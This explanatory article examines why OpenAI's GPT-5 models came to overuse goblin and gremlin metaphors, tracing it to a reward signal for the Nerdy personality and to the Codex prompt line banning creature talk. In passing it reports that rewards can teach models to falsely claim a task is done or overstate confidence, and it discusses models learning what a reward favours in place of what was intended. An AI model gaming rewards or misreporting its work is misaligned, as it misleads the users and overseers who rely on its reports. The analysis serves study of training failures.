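# Why OpenAI's GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins, and what OpenAI changed

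## Background: ChatGPT's personalities and how the models are trained

Between November 2025 and April 2026, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT developed a habit of comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and did so more with successive releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a post published on 29 April, traces the habit to the training of "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT style. One of the scores that OpenAI used to train the style tended to be higher for answers with creature words, and the habit spread to answers for people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI retired the style in March 2026, removed the score from its training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Its newest model, GPT-5.5, had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also gave that model a written instruction to avoid the subject when it works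 as a coding assistant.

### The products and the models

More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT by November 2025, according to the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and Codex writes the code, tests it and fixes what fails. Developers run it in a terminal, in a code editor or on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the company's staff use Codex every week.

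Both products run on OpenAI's GPT models. The three that matter most to the goblin story are GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The table below starts with GPT-5 because the Nerdy style began with that model. Its dates come from OpenAI's launch announcements and *Model Release Notes*.

| Model | Release | The Nerdy style in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Available, under the name "Nerd" |
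| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Available, under the name "Nerdy" |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Available until mid-March |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Never available |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 came in between. Several of these releases have an "Instant" version for quick replies and a "Thinking" version that reasons before it answers. OpenAI also built separate coding variants for Codex, such as GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI merged these into its general model and released the result in ChatGPT and Codex together, so a quirk of the general model could now appear in Codex too.

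### What a user could choose

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced ChatGPT's first four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, as a research preview for all users. Fortune (2025) listed the same four in its launch report. Press accounts differ on when the personality setting began, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) says only that it has existed "for a while now". Three months after the launch, OpenAI changed the options, as described in its *GPT‑5.1* (2025). It updated Listener and Robot, renamed them Friendly and Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Cynic and Nerd became Cynical and Nerdy, which OpenAI said would otherwise stay the same. With the default style, users had eight choices, and their choice applied to whichever model they were talking to.

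So the option arrived with GPT-5, and GPT-5.1 only changed its name. OpenAI first saw the goblin habit clearly after the launch of GPT-5.1, by which time people had been able to pick Nerd for three months. If the option stayed the same, its arrival cannot explain a rise that came in November. Something in the newer model probably explains the rise.

Training for the Nerdy personality may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also made GPT-5.1 Instant warmer by default and advertised its playfulness. GPT-5.1 Thinking had become more casual too. In one of OpenAI's side-by-side samples, a user asks for an explanation of two baseball statistics. GPT-5 offers a "clean, no-nonsense explainer", while GPT-5.1 Thinking opens with "Nice, nerd stat time". A chatbot that is more playful by default might well use more whimsical metaphors, whichever personality the user had chosen. The habit was detected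 in November, but OpenAI has said it may have started before GPT-5.1.

OpenAI explains on its help page that choosing a personality changes ChatGPT's style and tone but not its abilities or safety rules. The personality also does not affect everything the model writes. For example, a user who has picked Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary code, without the chattiness. Saved memories, custom instructions and requests in the conversation can mute or override a personality.

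The help page no longer lists Nerdy, but it shows how the remaining styles answer the same questions. The Friendly answer to a question about whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket describes "a fuzzy chaos gremlin" swatting at balls for treats. This shows how naturally such a word fits a light, chatty style, but it is weak evidence of a habit, because it is only one sample answer and the user had brought up the raccoon.

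### How the choice reached the model

A language model continues the text it is given, one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Developers therefore usually set a model's manner with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that tells the model how to behave. When a user had selected Nerdy, ChatGPT put a description of the Nerdy character before the conversation, and the model based its replies on both.

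OpenAI has published part of that description. It describes the model as a playful and wise mentor who is unashamedly nerdy and passionate about truth, philosophy, the scientific method and critical thinking. The model should treat the world as complex and strange, and enjoy the strangeness. It should discuss weighty subjects without taking itself too seriously, and it must "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

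The published passages of the prompt don't mention goblins or any other creature. They ask the model to be playful but don't say how. OpenAI concluded that the wording only partly explained the quirkiness, which seems fair because a model could follow every line of it with puns or with jokes about other subjects.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks system instructions above developer instructions, and developer instructions above user instructions. The later instruction about goblins, given to GPT-5.5 in Codex, is at the developer level. Like the Nerdy prompt, it is text given to the model before it starts work, and OpenAI can add or delete such text quickly without retraining the model. In January 2026, for instance, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through a "Personality System Prompt Update".

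### How training shapes an answer

Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how likely each possible next word is. Unlike a prompt, these adjustments remain after the conversation ends. OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained the GPT-5 series, but the general stages are standard across the industry.

OpenAI's help page shows how different ChatGPT personalities might answer the question "How does photosynthesis work?" The Efficient sample begins "Light energy converts carbon dioxide and water into glucose and oxygen". The Quirky sample calls photosynthesis "the quiet alchemy plants perform while pretending to be ordinary greenery". Both are accurate enough as openings, but they differ in style, and each stage of training handles that difference differently.

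In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. That text includes school biology books as well as comic essays, fantasy novels and forum jokes. Nobody marks either the textbook style or the playful style of writing about plants as the right one. The model learns that both exist and roughly which contexts each appears in. It also learns the word "goblin" and the many ways people use it.

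In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, the developer supplies questions with example answers, and the model learns to imitate the examples. Training makes each word of an example answer more likely after similar questions. If the example for photosynthesis is the playful one, "alchemy" becomes more likely along with the useful facts, because the model learns the style of an answer as well as its content. People write some of the examples and earlier models write others, so a new model can pick up an earlier model's mannerisms.

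Reinforcement learning, or RL, dispenses with the example to copy. The model writes its own answers to a question, usually several of them, and each of these answers is a rollout. A grader then scores every rollout, and training adjusts the weights so that the kinds of answer with high scores become more likely. A score of this sort is a reward signal. A training run may combine many of them, for correctness, say, for obedience to instructions and for style, and in the simplest case the total is a weighted sum:

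R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each r is a reward signal, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two photosynthesis answers both earn 1 for correctness, and that a playfulness signal gives the plain one 0.2 and the playful one 0.9. With equal weights of 1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.9, and training moves the model towards the playful answer. If the developer switches off the playfulness signal, the two answers tie. In the basic version of the method, the total applies to the whole answer, so a total of 1.9 doesn't show whether the charm lay in the alchemy, the pretending plants or the rhythm of the sentence.

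The model therefore learns what scores well, which can differ from what the designers intended. OpenAI knew this long before the goblins appeared, and warned when it launched GPT-5 that rewards may teach reasoning models to lie about having completed a task or to sound too sure of a doubtful answer. It had tested for this by removing every image from a set of questions about images. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The test cannot prove that reward caused this behaviour, though that explanation is plausible. A misplaced metaphor does much less harm than a made-up answer about an image, but it could arise in the same general way.

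The last ingredient is preference data, which consists of two or more answers to the same question and a record of which one a judge, either a person or another model, preferred. In the photosynthesis example, the judge might prefer the playful answer to the plain one. Developers can train a separate model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as a reward signal in RL, or they can adjust the chatbot directly towards the preferred answers. Either way, if the judge favours whimsical answers, the chatbot learns to write more whimsically.

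### A personality can be both prompted and trained

A company can create a personality using only a system prompt. It writes a description of the personality, puts it before the conversation and relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the style disappears when the prompt is removed. OpenAI's first announcement of the four presets, in August 2025, seems to describe this method, since it credits them to improvements in how well users could steer the model.

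For Nerdy, OpenAI used a reward signal designed to encourage the style, as well as a system prompt. During RL, the model produced rollouts with the Nerdy prompt in place, and this signal scored them. OpenAI probably did this because models often follow a style prompt only partly or drift away from it after a few exchanges, and rewarding the style makes them keep to it. OpenAI has not said when it began this training, so the Nerd personality of August 2025 may have been a prompt alone or may already have involved this training.

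OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the eight personalities shared a model. Training under the Nerdy prompt therefore adjusted the same weights that answered users on the default setting. Because the prompt is part of its input, a model can in principle learn to be whimsical only with that prompt, but RL does not force what it learns under one prompt to stay there.

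If the goblin mentions came only from the wording of the Nerdy prompt, people who had never selected Nerdy should have seen no more of them than before, and deleting the prompt should have ended the increase. If they came from training, they could appear in anyone's conversation and continue after the Nerdy setting was removed.

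## How the habit came to light

OpenAI's post links to a Reddit thread from April 2025 as a possible early sign of the habit. At the time, ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model from the generation before GPT-5, and OpenAI did not add the Nerd option until four months later.

Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, dates the earliest "gremlin" in the writer's own chats to 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o. The word appears often in March and April 2025, and "goblin" first appears on 27 March. GPT-5 used "gremlin" on 8 August, the day after its release.

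One person's chats can't show how common the words were, and people use them too, so a few uses of "gremlin" hardly amount to a habit. But the dates make it unlikely that training for the Nerdy personality introduced the usage. The training probably made an existing usage more frequent.

Ace Linguist had assumed that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to talk like this to sound young. Users of the blogging site Tumblr have long called themselves gremlins and goblins, and in 2024 OpenAI reportedly made deals for data from both Tumblr and Reddit. It is unknown whether any of that text arrived in time to train the models. If it did, it could explain where they learned the phrase "chaos gremlin", but not why they mentioned the creatures more often from one release to the next.

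### Complaints about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that its general manner was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by checking for verbal tics, which are words or phrases that a model uses far more often than their meaning calls for. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those two words in the check. Both had become more common, but the company did not find the increase especially alarming.

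Landymore is harsher in *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins*, an article for the technology site Futurism, writing that the researchers "chose to ignore it". OpenAI's account mentions no action on the goblins before March 2026.

By then users were complaining about goblins in particular. Soon after GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, a user called pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The user wrote that since the update ChatGPT had used "goblin", or occasionally "gremlin", in almost every conversation. In one recent chat it had used "goblin" three times in four messages. ChatGPT warned that something could quickly become "legal goblins", compared hiding exclusions to the work of "little goblins", and introduced another point as "the important goblin".

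The first two are recognisable metaphors that describe something troublesome or sneaky as a small creature. The last is barely a metaphor, since "goblin" just replaces the usual "point" or "catch".

pants2 linked to two Reddit threads with the same complaint and asked other people to search their own histories. One reply reported a goblin or gremlin about once an hour. Others offered explanations. A user called HPSimulator pointed out that engineers already talk of "gremlins in the machine" as shorthand for hidden, unpredictable trouble, so a model that explains things for a living might favour such a compact word. Another, muzani, wondered about a watermark, a deliberate bias in word choice that would let a company recognise its own model's text, and suggested that OpenAI had set it too strong.

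HPSimulator's idea fits the examples, since legal small print is the kind of messy system that people describe this way. But it doesn't explain why the mentions surged with one particular release. Nobody in the thread suspected the Nerdy setting, and they had little chance to, because users see only their own chats, while OpenAI could compare traffic from people who had chosen different personalities. The company retired Nerdy in the middle of that month and published its explanation about six weeks later, after the release of another model.

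### What users of GPT-5.5 saw

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the best-known examples come from the following days. Barron Roth, a product manager at Google, was running the model in OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as an agent and carry out tasks for its user. According to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, Roth posted what looked like a search of his chat logs, showing at least one agent using "goblin" in several messages in a single day. The Gizmodo writer thought the model was using the word roughly as a person might use "thingy".

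Roth also told The Wall Street Journal that the bot had described a flaw in his code as a "classic little goblin", according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*. He counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins.

Other programmers had similar stories. Landymore found one X user whose model kept calling bugs "goblins" and "gremlins", and another who reported that Codex had randomly used the phrase "goblin with a flashlight" when referring to a bug fix. A third had posted a chat log with nearly a dozen mentions of goblins. The habit also appeared outside programming. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes "ovens are filthy little goblins" among the phrases it collected.

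People post the examples that amuse or annoy them, so a collection like this shows what the habit looked like but very little about how often it occurred. Some broader public evidence came from LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of rival models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that LM Arena had found signs of the habit in its own traffic.

### The line in the Codex file

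OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, on GitHub. One of the files, models.json, contains the instructions that Codex gives GPT-5.5 before the user's request. In late April, the X user arb8020 noticed a strange line in the file and posted it, remarking that it seemed to be duplicated. *Why Did OpenAI's ChatGPT Keep Gabbing About Goblins* (Blood, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 April, but the post embedded in the article is dated 28 April. A time zone difference would explain the discrepancy.

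On 28 April, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted in full a sentence he identified as part of the "base_instructions" for GPT-5.5. It begins "Never talk about goblins" and extends the ban to gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures, unless they are clearly relevant to what the user has asked. The instructions for earlier models contained nothing like it, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's Coding AI Has an Unexpected Goblin Problem That Required Digital Exorcism*.

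Reports disagree about how many times the line occurs. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* says it appears twice, and the site's earlier article had printed both passages. In one, the line follows a rule that the tone of the final answer must match the model's personality. In the other, it follows a ban on platitudes in which the model promises to do something good rather than something obviously bad. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) says the line appears four times in the code.

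Both counts can be right, because Gizmodo counted occurrences in the prompt and Techflie counted them in the whole code. If only GPT-5.5 has the line, the two extra occurrences can't come from the instructions for other models. Most likely, the file stores two versions of GPT-5.5's prompt, each containing the line twice.

It is less clear why the line appears twice in one prompt, and OpenAI's post does not discuss the repetition. Gizmodo took it as a sign of how much the point mattered to the developers, but it could equally be an editing mistake, which is closer to how arb8020 described it.

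The choice of creatures also puzzled people. Gizmodo considered whether the words might be canaries, odd terms that a developer plants in a prompt to detect when an attacker has tampered with it or extracted it. It rejected the idea because canary words would probably be more random than a list of creatures. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* suggested that a tester might have reported an ordinary figure of speech as bizarre, not knowing that engineers have blamed gremlins for mysterious faults since the early days of aviation. The same commenter wondered whether a language model had written the list after being asked to rule out gremlins and similar creatures.

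OpenAI soon gave a simpler reason for the line. Its employees had noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins often as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added the line to curb the habit. The line lists the same creatures that OpenAI's investigation had identified as overused.

### Jokes, suspicion and an explanation

Will Knight reported the instruction in Wired on Tuesday 28 April, and other outlets followed. They had little information at first, because OpenAI did not immediately answer Wired's request for comment or, that night, Gizmodo's. Wired suggested that tools such as OpenClaw might be partly responsible. According to the passage that Ace Linguist quotes from the article, an "agentic harness" of this kind adds a lot of text to the model's prompt, including facts from long-term memory, which might make misbehaviour more likely. pants2 had noticed the same goblin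 references about seven weeks earlier in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with a different model, but the suspicion was reasonable while Roth's agents were the prominent example.

Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, gave the first partial confirmation. He replied to Roth on X that the behaviour Roth had found was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction. His wording allows for other reasons, but OpenAI's later post gives none.

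By this time the goblins were a meme. Users imagined a "Goblin Mode" they could switch on and off, and Pash posted about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Codex seemed to be having "a ChatGPT moment" and then corrected this to "a goblin moment", according to Gadget Review. Altman also posted a screenshot of a joke prompt, which Landymore quotes: "start training GPT-6, you can have the whole cluster. extra goblins." OpenAI drew attention to the ban in a post on X.

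The good humour made some people suspicious. Gizmodo mentions speculation that OpenAI was using the goblins to get attention at a difficult time for the company, and recalls the craze a year earlier for ChatGPT images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. Pash replied that "it really isn't a marketing gimmick". An employee's denial doesn't settle much by itself, but the dates support it. Users had been complaining about goblins since early March, when there was no Codex instruction to promote. OpenAI certainly enjoyed the joke once it had spread, but that doesn't mean the company staged it.

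Some users tried to reproduce the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted a day after arb8020's post, describes about an hour of tests on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which mostly failed to bring out goblins. The tests used OpenAI's programming interface, which gives access to the models without ChatGPT's own prompts. Each model answered each question ten times without a system prompt and ten times with the Codex prompt, which includes the ban. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Without a system prompt, only GPT-5.2 answered "goblin", in five of its ten answers. With the Codex prompt, GPT-5.4 gave that answer three times and GPT-5.2 once. When asked without a system prompt for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times, while GPT-5.5 mostly answered "garden".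 With the Codex prompt, no model answered "goblin" to that question. An open question about fantasy and adventure, asked without a system prompt, produced one goblin in ten answers from GPT-5, one from GPT-5.1 and none from the newer models.

The one result that stood out was that the Codex system prompt made the models more likely to call goblins good. Asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten without a system prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers to ten. The writer doubted that reinforcement learning had caused the habit, because a trained habit should have shown up in these tests. The writer leaned towards the idea that playing the part of a coding assistant sometimes brought it out.

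However, the tests were a poor match for the complaints, which were about goblins used as metaphors in conversations about contracts, ovens and software bugs. A model can overuse "goblin" this way and still name a giraffe when asked for an animal. Tone also seems to matter. One commenter on the post had asked for a wry sense of humour in ChatGPT's standing instructions. After the commenter praised a goblin joke from GPT-5.5, goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn of that conversation. Ace Linguist, who always addresses Codex in an authoritative voice, had never seen a goblin there and suspected that casual talk prompted the goblins.

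OpenAI published its explanation on Wednesday 29 April, the day after Wired's article. OpenAI blamed reinforcement learning, as some people had guessed, and named the Nerdy personality as the source, which few people had guessed publicly.

The press repeated this explanation widely but sometimes imprecisely. The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI had given the strict instructions to ChatGPT, but the published line was for Codex. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* treated the nerdy style as a part of Codex's personality that had spread, although Nerdy was a ChatGPT setting. Mother Jones attributed the high scores for playful answers to human evaluators, whereas OpenAI's post mentions only a reward signal.

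Mother Jones also compared the affair with an episode in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In both cases, a chatbot kept returning to a subject nobody had raised. xAI attributed Grok's behavior to an employee's "unauthorized modification", while OpenAI said the goblin habit had developed over several releases as a side effect of its ordinary training, without any tampering.

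## How OpenAI traced the cause

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI first checked whether particular words had become more common in ChatGPT since the launch. It found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

After the launch, "goblin" was 2.75 times as common as before (a 175% rise), and "gremlin" was 1.52 times as common. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. If one answer in 100,000 contained "goblin" before the launch, most people would never see the word even after the rise. If the old rate was one in 200, a regular user might now see it every few days. OpenAI's lack of alarm suggests that the rate was low.

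The percentages also don't show which word was more common. In the chats that Ace Linguist searched, "gremlin" first appeared four months before "goblin". To use invented numbers, if "gremlin" rose from 100 to 152 uses per million answers and "goblin" from 20 to 55, "goblin" would have the larger percentage rise, but "gremlin" would still be far more common and would have gained more uses.

Comparing answers before and after a launch can also mislead because users may change what they ask about. A popular new game with goblins in it would raise the count without any change in the model. That is unlikely to explain a rise in both words just after a launch, but a word count can't rule it out or show what changed in the model.

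The blogger andreea points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI's account then stops addressing the original complaint. Users had objected to the model's manner, but OpenAI published figures for the use of two nouns. It has not said whether the model became more complimentary or chummy over the same period.

### Why ordinary tests missed the habit

OpenAI says that the mentions of goblins appeared gradually, without a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training measurement. Most faults in a new model produce one of these signals, which lets engineers trace the fault to a specific change.

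An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking them. A coding evaluation runs the model's code, and a factual one checks the answer, so a model that fixes a bug and then calls it a little goblin still gets full marks. The training measurements probably looked good too, since a rising score on the Nerdy reward would have suggested that the personality was becoming nerdier, as intended.

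Rare words are also hard to catch in a small sample. If one answer in 1,000 contained "goblin" before the launch (again an invented figure), a test with 500 answers would find an average of 0.5 answers with the word. After a 175% rise, it would find about 1.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The type of question matters too. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned goblins in response to the short, isolated questions in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, even though the habit was already notorious.

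The safety researcher's hunch mattered because it gave OpenAI two words to count. ChatGPT has enough traffic to reveal a change in the use of a rare word, but the frequency of thousands of words changes when a new model comes out, often because of the news or the season. If OpenAI had compared every word before and after the launch, "goblin" would have been one odd entry in a very long list. Counting just the two words showed that the hunch was right.

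*The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues that people noticed the habit only because it involved a single noun, which anyone can spot and a text search can find. A drift in formatting, or in how confidently a model states things, would be much harder to see. The complaints of March 2026 fit this argument, since users such as pants2 spotted the conspicuous word without OpenAI's statistics.

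Riedl told Northeastern Global News (2026) that companies give a whole data centre to a training run for months and have little influence over it once it starts, so they may not discover an unwanted behaviour until months later. OpenAI began searching for the cause about four months after its first count.

### Comparing the personalities

When GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions, OpenAI grouped ChatGPT's responses by the personality the user had selected. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

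To compare the rates, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

So the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response under the other settings. Suppose that a million responses contained 3,000 mentions, an invented total that doesn't affect the ratio. Nerdy would account for 25,000 of the responses and about 2,000 of the mentions, or one for every 12 or 13 responses. The other 975,000 responses would contain about 1,000 mentions, or roughly one for every 1,000 responses.

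OpenAI took this as evidence against the idea that the model was just picking up an internet trend, because a trend should have spread more evenly. andreea calls this reasoning reasonable but not enough, because the internet could have supplied the vocabulary while the reward determined how often the model used it. The objection is a good one, since the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language and might bring out a trendy word that the model had learned elsewhere and rarely used in plainer answers.

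The people who chose Nerdy may also have differed from other users, for example by asking more often about fantasy games or joking more with the model. This could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe it explains a factor of 78.

OpenAI also published a chart of how much goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under each personality. These are the figures in PC Gamer's reading of OpenAI's chart, with the multiples worked out from them:

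| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | about 40 times as many |
| Quirky | +737% | about 8 times as many |
| Friendly | +265% | about 3.7 times as many |
| Default | +64% | about 1.6 times as many |
| Efficient, Professional | a fall | fewer |

*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, gives the same figure for Nerdy but reports a 3.2% fall for the default personality. PC Gamer's list is fuller and probably right, and the 3.2% may belong to one of the two personalities whose figures fell. The blog post also credits OpenAI with finding that creature words were too rare in the pretraining data to explain the habit, but OpenAI's account contains no such analysis.

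The chart allows a rough estimate of the gap under the older model, GPT-5.2. Mentions grew about 24 times as much under Nerdy as under the default personality (39.8 divided by 1.64). If mentions under the other settings together grew about as much as under the default, and the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, then the gap under GPT-5.2 was only about threefold. Heavy use of Quirky or Friendly would raise that estimate somewhat, and the 3.2% fall would lower it, but it would stay far below 78.

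GPT-5.2 also offered the Nerdy personality. If OpenAI barely changed the prompt between the two models, the prompt's wording can't explain a fortyfold rise, and the tastes of Nerdy users probably didn't change that much in a few months. More likely, the newer model responded differently to the same prompt. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the growth across releases and began to suspect the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

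### Comparing scores on the same task

To test that suspicion, OpenAI used Codex to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither word. It then looked at how the reward signals had scored the two groups, and the Nerdy reward "stood out immediately".

OpenAI has not published its exact calculation, but the basic quantity, which it calls uplift, is probably something like this:

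uplift = average score with a creature word − average score without one

Suppose the task is to explain why a program runs out of memory, and the model writes eight answers. Three mention a goblin, and their average score under the Nerdy reward is 0.70. The other five average 0.62. The difference, 0.08, is the uplift for this task. The uplift for a dataset (one collection of training tasks) is the average across all its tasks.

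Comparing the two groups of answers within the same task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result. A request for a comic fantasy story will produce many goblins and high scores for playfulness, while a request to convert a date will produce neither. If OpenAI had pooled the answers from all tasks, those with goblins would have tended to score higher even if mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward.

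In 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit, the Nerdy reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them. OpenAI has not published how much higher the scores were. The Deep Feed (2026), a news digest, mistook the share of datasets for the size of the preference when it reported that the reward scored these answers "76.2% more favorably".

OpenAI also hasn't published the number of datasets, which affects how strong the evidence is. If creature words made no difference to the score, each dataset would have about an even chance of showing positive uplift. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive, and chance alone would make 16 or more positive about once in 75 tries. That would be fairly good evidence that the signal favored creature words if OpenAI already suspected it, but weaker evidence if the company had picked it as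 the most striking of dozens. With several hundred datasets, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, unless many of them contained nearly the same tasks.

In the remaining 23.8% of datasets, answers with creature words scored the same or lower. OpenAI has not described the tasks in these datasets. It also has not published the results for the other reward signals, so readers cannot check its claim that the Nerdy reward stood out.

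It is also unclear what the Nerdy reward was. andreea lists several possibilities, including a separate reward model, a language model acting as judge, human preferences and a style classifier. If people had chosen the goblin answers, the habit would at least partly reflect their taste, whereas if a language model had chosen them, it might reflect a quirk of that model that no person shared.

The audit could explain why goblin mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, but not why they also appeared without it. OpenAI investigated that separately by tracking goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt.

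### The other creatures, and the frog

OpenAI started with "goblin" and "gremlin" because a researcher had noticed those two words. A later search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples containing them. Looking further, OpenAI identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words too. It also examined "frog" and found that most uses were legitimate.

OpenAI does not explain how it made this distinction, but counting words can't have been enough. "Frog" belongs in an answer about amphibians, and "troll" belongs in one about Norwegian folklore or online harassment. To decide whether a word is a tic, a person or another model has to read it in context and judge whether the user's question called for it. The exception for "frog" shows that OpenAI did not treat every animal it searched for as a tic.

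There is less public evidence for the later additions than for the first two words. Ace Linguist had seen ChatGPT mention raccoons, especially "raccoons in a trenchcoat", though far less often than gremlins, and had never seen it mention trolls, ogres or pigeons. LM Arena did include "troll" in a plot of creature words in successive GPT models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes LM Arena as presenting the plot with the comment "It's true". LM Arena added that it had not instructed the models to avoid gremlins. The plot is valuable because its data did not come from OpenAI, but it can only confirm that the habit existed.

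The published audit result covers only "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI makes the broader claim that it unknowingly gave high rewards to "metaphors with creatures". This may well be true, since a reward that favours goblin metaphors could easily favour raccoon metaphors too, but OpenAI has published no uplift figures for the other four words.

andreea also asks why only creatures should have been affected. The same reward might have encouraged certain sentence patterns, kinds of joke or technical metaphors, none of which a search for nouns would find. OpenAI has not reported checking for these.

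### What would test the cause more directly

The audit found that answers mentioning goblins tended to score higher, but the word itself may not have raised their scores. An answer that calls a memory leak a goblin is probably livelier throughout, with more jokes and comparisons, and that style may have earned the higher reward.

One way to test whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score is to change it and leave the rest of the answer alone. For example, an answer containing "a little goblin in the cache" could be scored again with "a little problem in the cache" in its place. If the score drops, the reward favoured the word. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this kind of test to preference models, which predict which answer people would choose. It generates pairs of answers that isolate one feature, such as length, and measures how often the model favours the version with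 more of that feature and how often its choice differs from a human one. The second measurement would be especially interesting for the goblins, because OpenAI has not said whether people liked the answers that its reward favoured.

A similar method might reduce the need for a lucky hunch. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that proposes features a reward model may wrongly favour. It proposed six from 50 pairs of answers scored by one such model. The researchers then had GPT-4o insert these features into rejected answers, changing as little else as possible, and used the results to retrain reward models to rely less on those features.

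Rewriting answers can show what the reward favours, but not how much the reward changed the finished model. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the model with and without the Nerdy reward, keep everything else the same, and compare how often each version mentioned goblins. If the version trained without the reward also had the habit, something other than the reward would have to be the cause.

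*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models to write short Python programs and rewarded them for passing tests. One group of runs used the original tests, which let some wrong programs through, and the other used stricter tests. The researchers ran each version five times with different random starting points, and repeated the comparison with three families of models. The lax tests brought 8.37 points of extra reward but no measured improvement on new tasks. Because the two groups used the same model, tasks and amount of computing and differed only in their tests, the researchers could attribute the extra reward to the lax tests. They limit their conclusions to 400 training steps at the scale they used.

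OpenAI does not report repeating GPT-5.4's training, either in full or from a saved copy of the model from before the personality training. A full repeat would be far too expensive to justify for a verbal tic, but the shorter experiment might be affordable. OpenAI's later changes to training can't substitute for such an experiment because it both removed the Nerdy reward and filtered creature words out of the data, so either change could explain why a later model mentions fewer goblins.

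Outside researchers can't run the experiment because they don't have the reward or the model's weights, but they can create a similar habit in another model. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers gave the small open model Qwen3-4B a prompt that began much like the Nerdy one and added, "You should always include Goblin in your answer". For supervised fine-tuning, they kept only the answers that mentioned a goblin. A model trained on these answers may help show how such a habit spreads, but it can't show that OpenAI's reward produced the habit by accident, because the researchers deliberately trained for goblin mentions.

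OpenAI's explanation is still the most convincing one available. Goblin mentions were concentrated in the one personality that the suspect reward was meant to encourage, they became much more common there between two models, and the reward tended to favour them even among answers to the same task. The reward very likely contributed to the habit, but how much is unclear. andreea complains that OpenAI gives no confidence intervals and does not separate the effects of the Nerdy prompt, the reward, the recycled training data and users who had started to talk like the model.

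andreea also suspects that the trouble was specific to the "Thinking" models, because OpenAI's chart of the habit over time appears to follow only those and leaves out GPT-5.3 Instant. A model's absence from a chart is weak evidence that it lacked the habit, though, and Ace Linguist's earliest gremlin came from GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the rates for its Instant models.

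## How a reward for playfulness came to favour goblins

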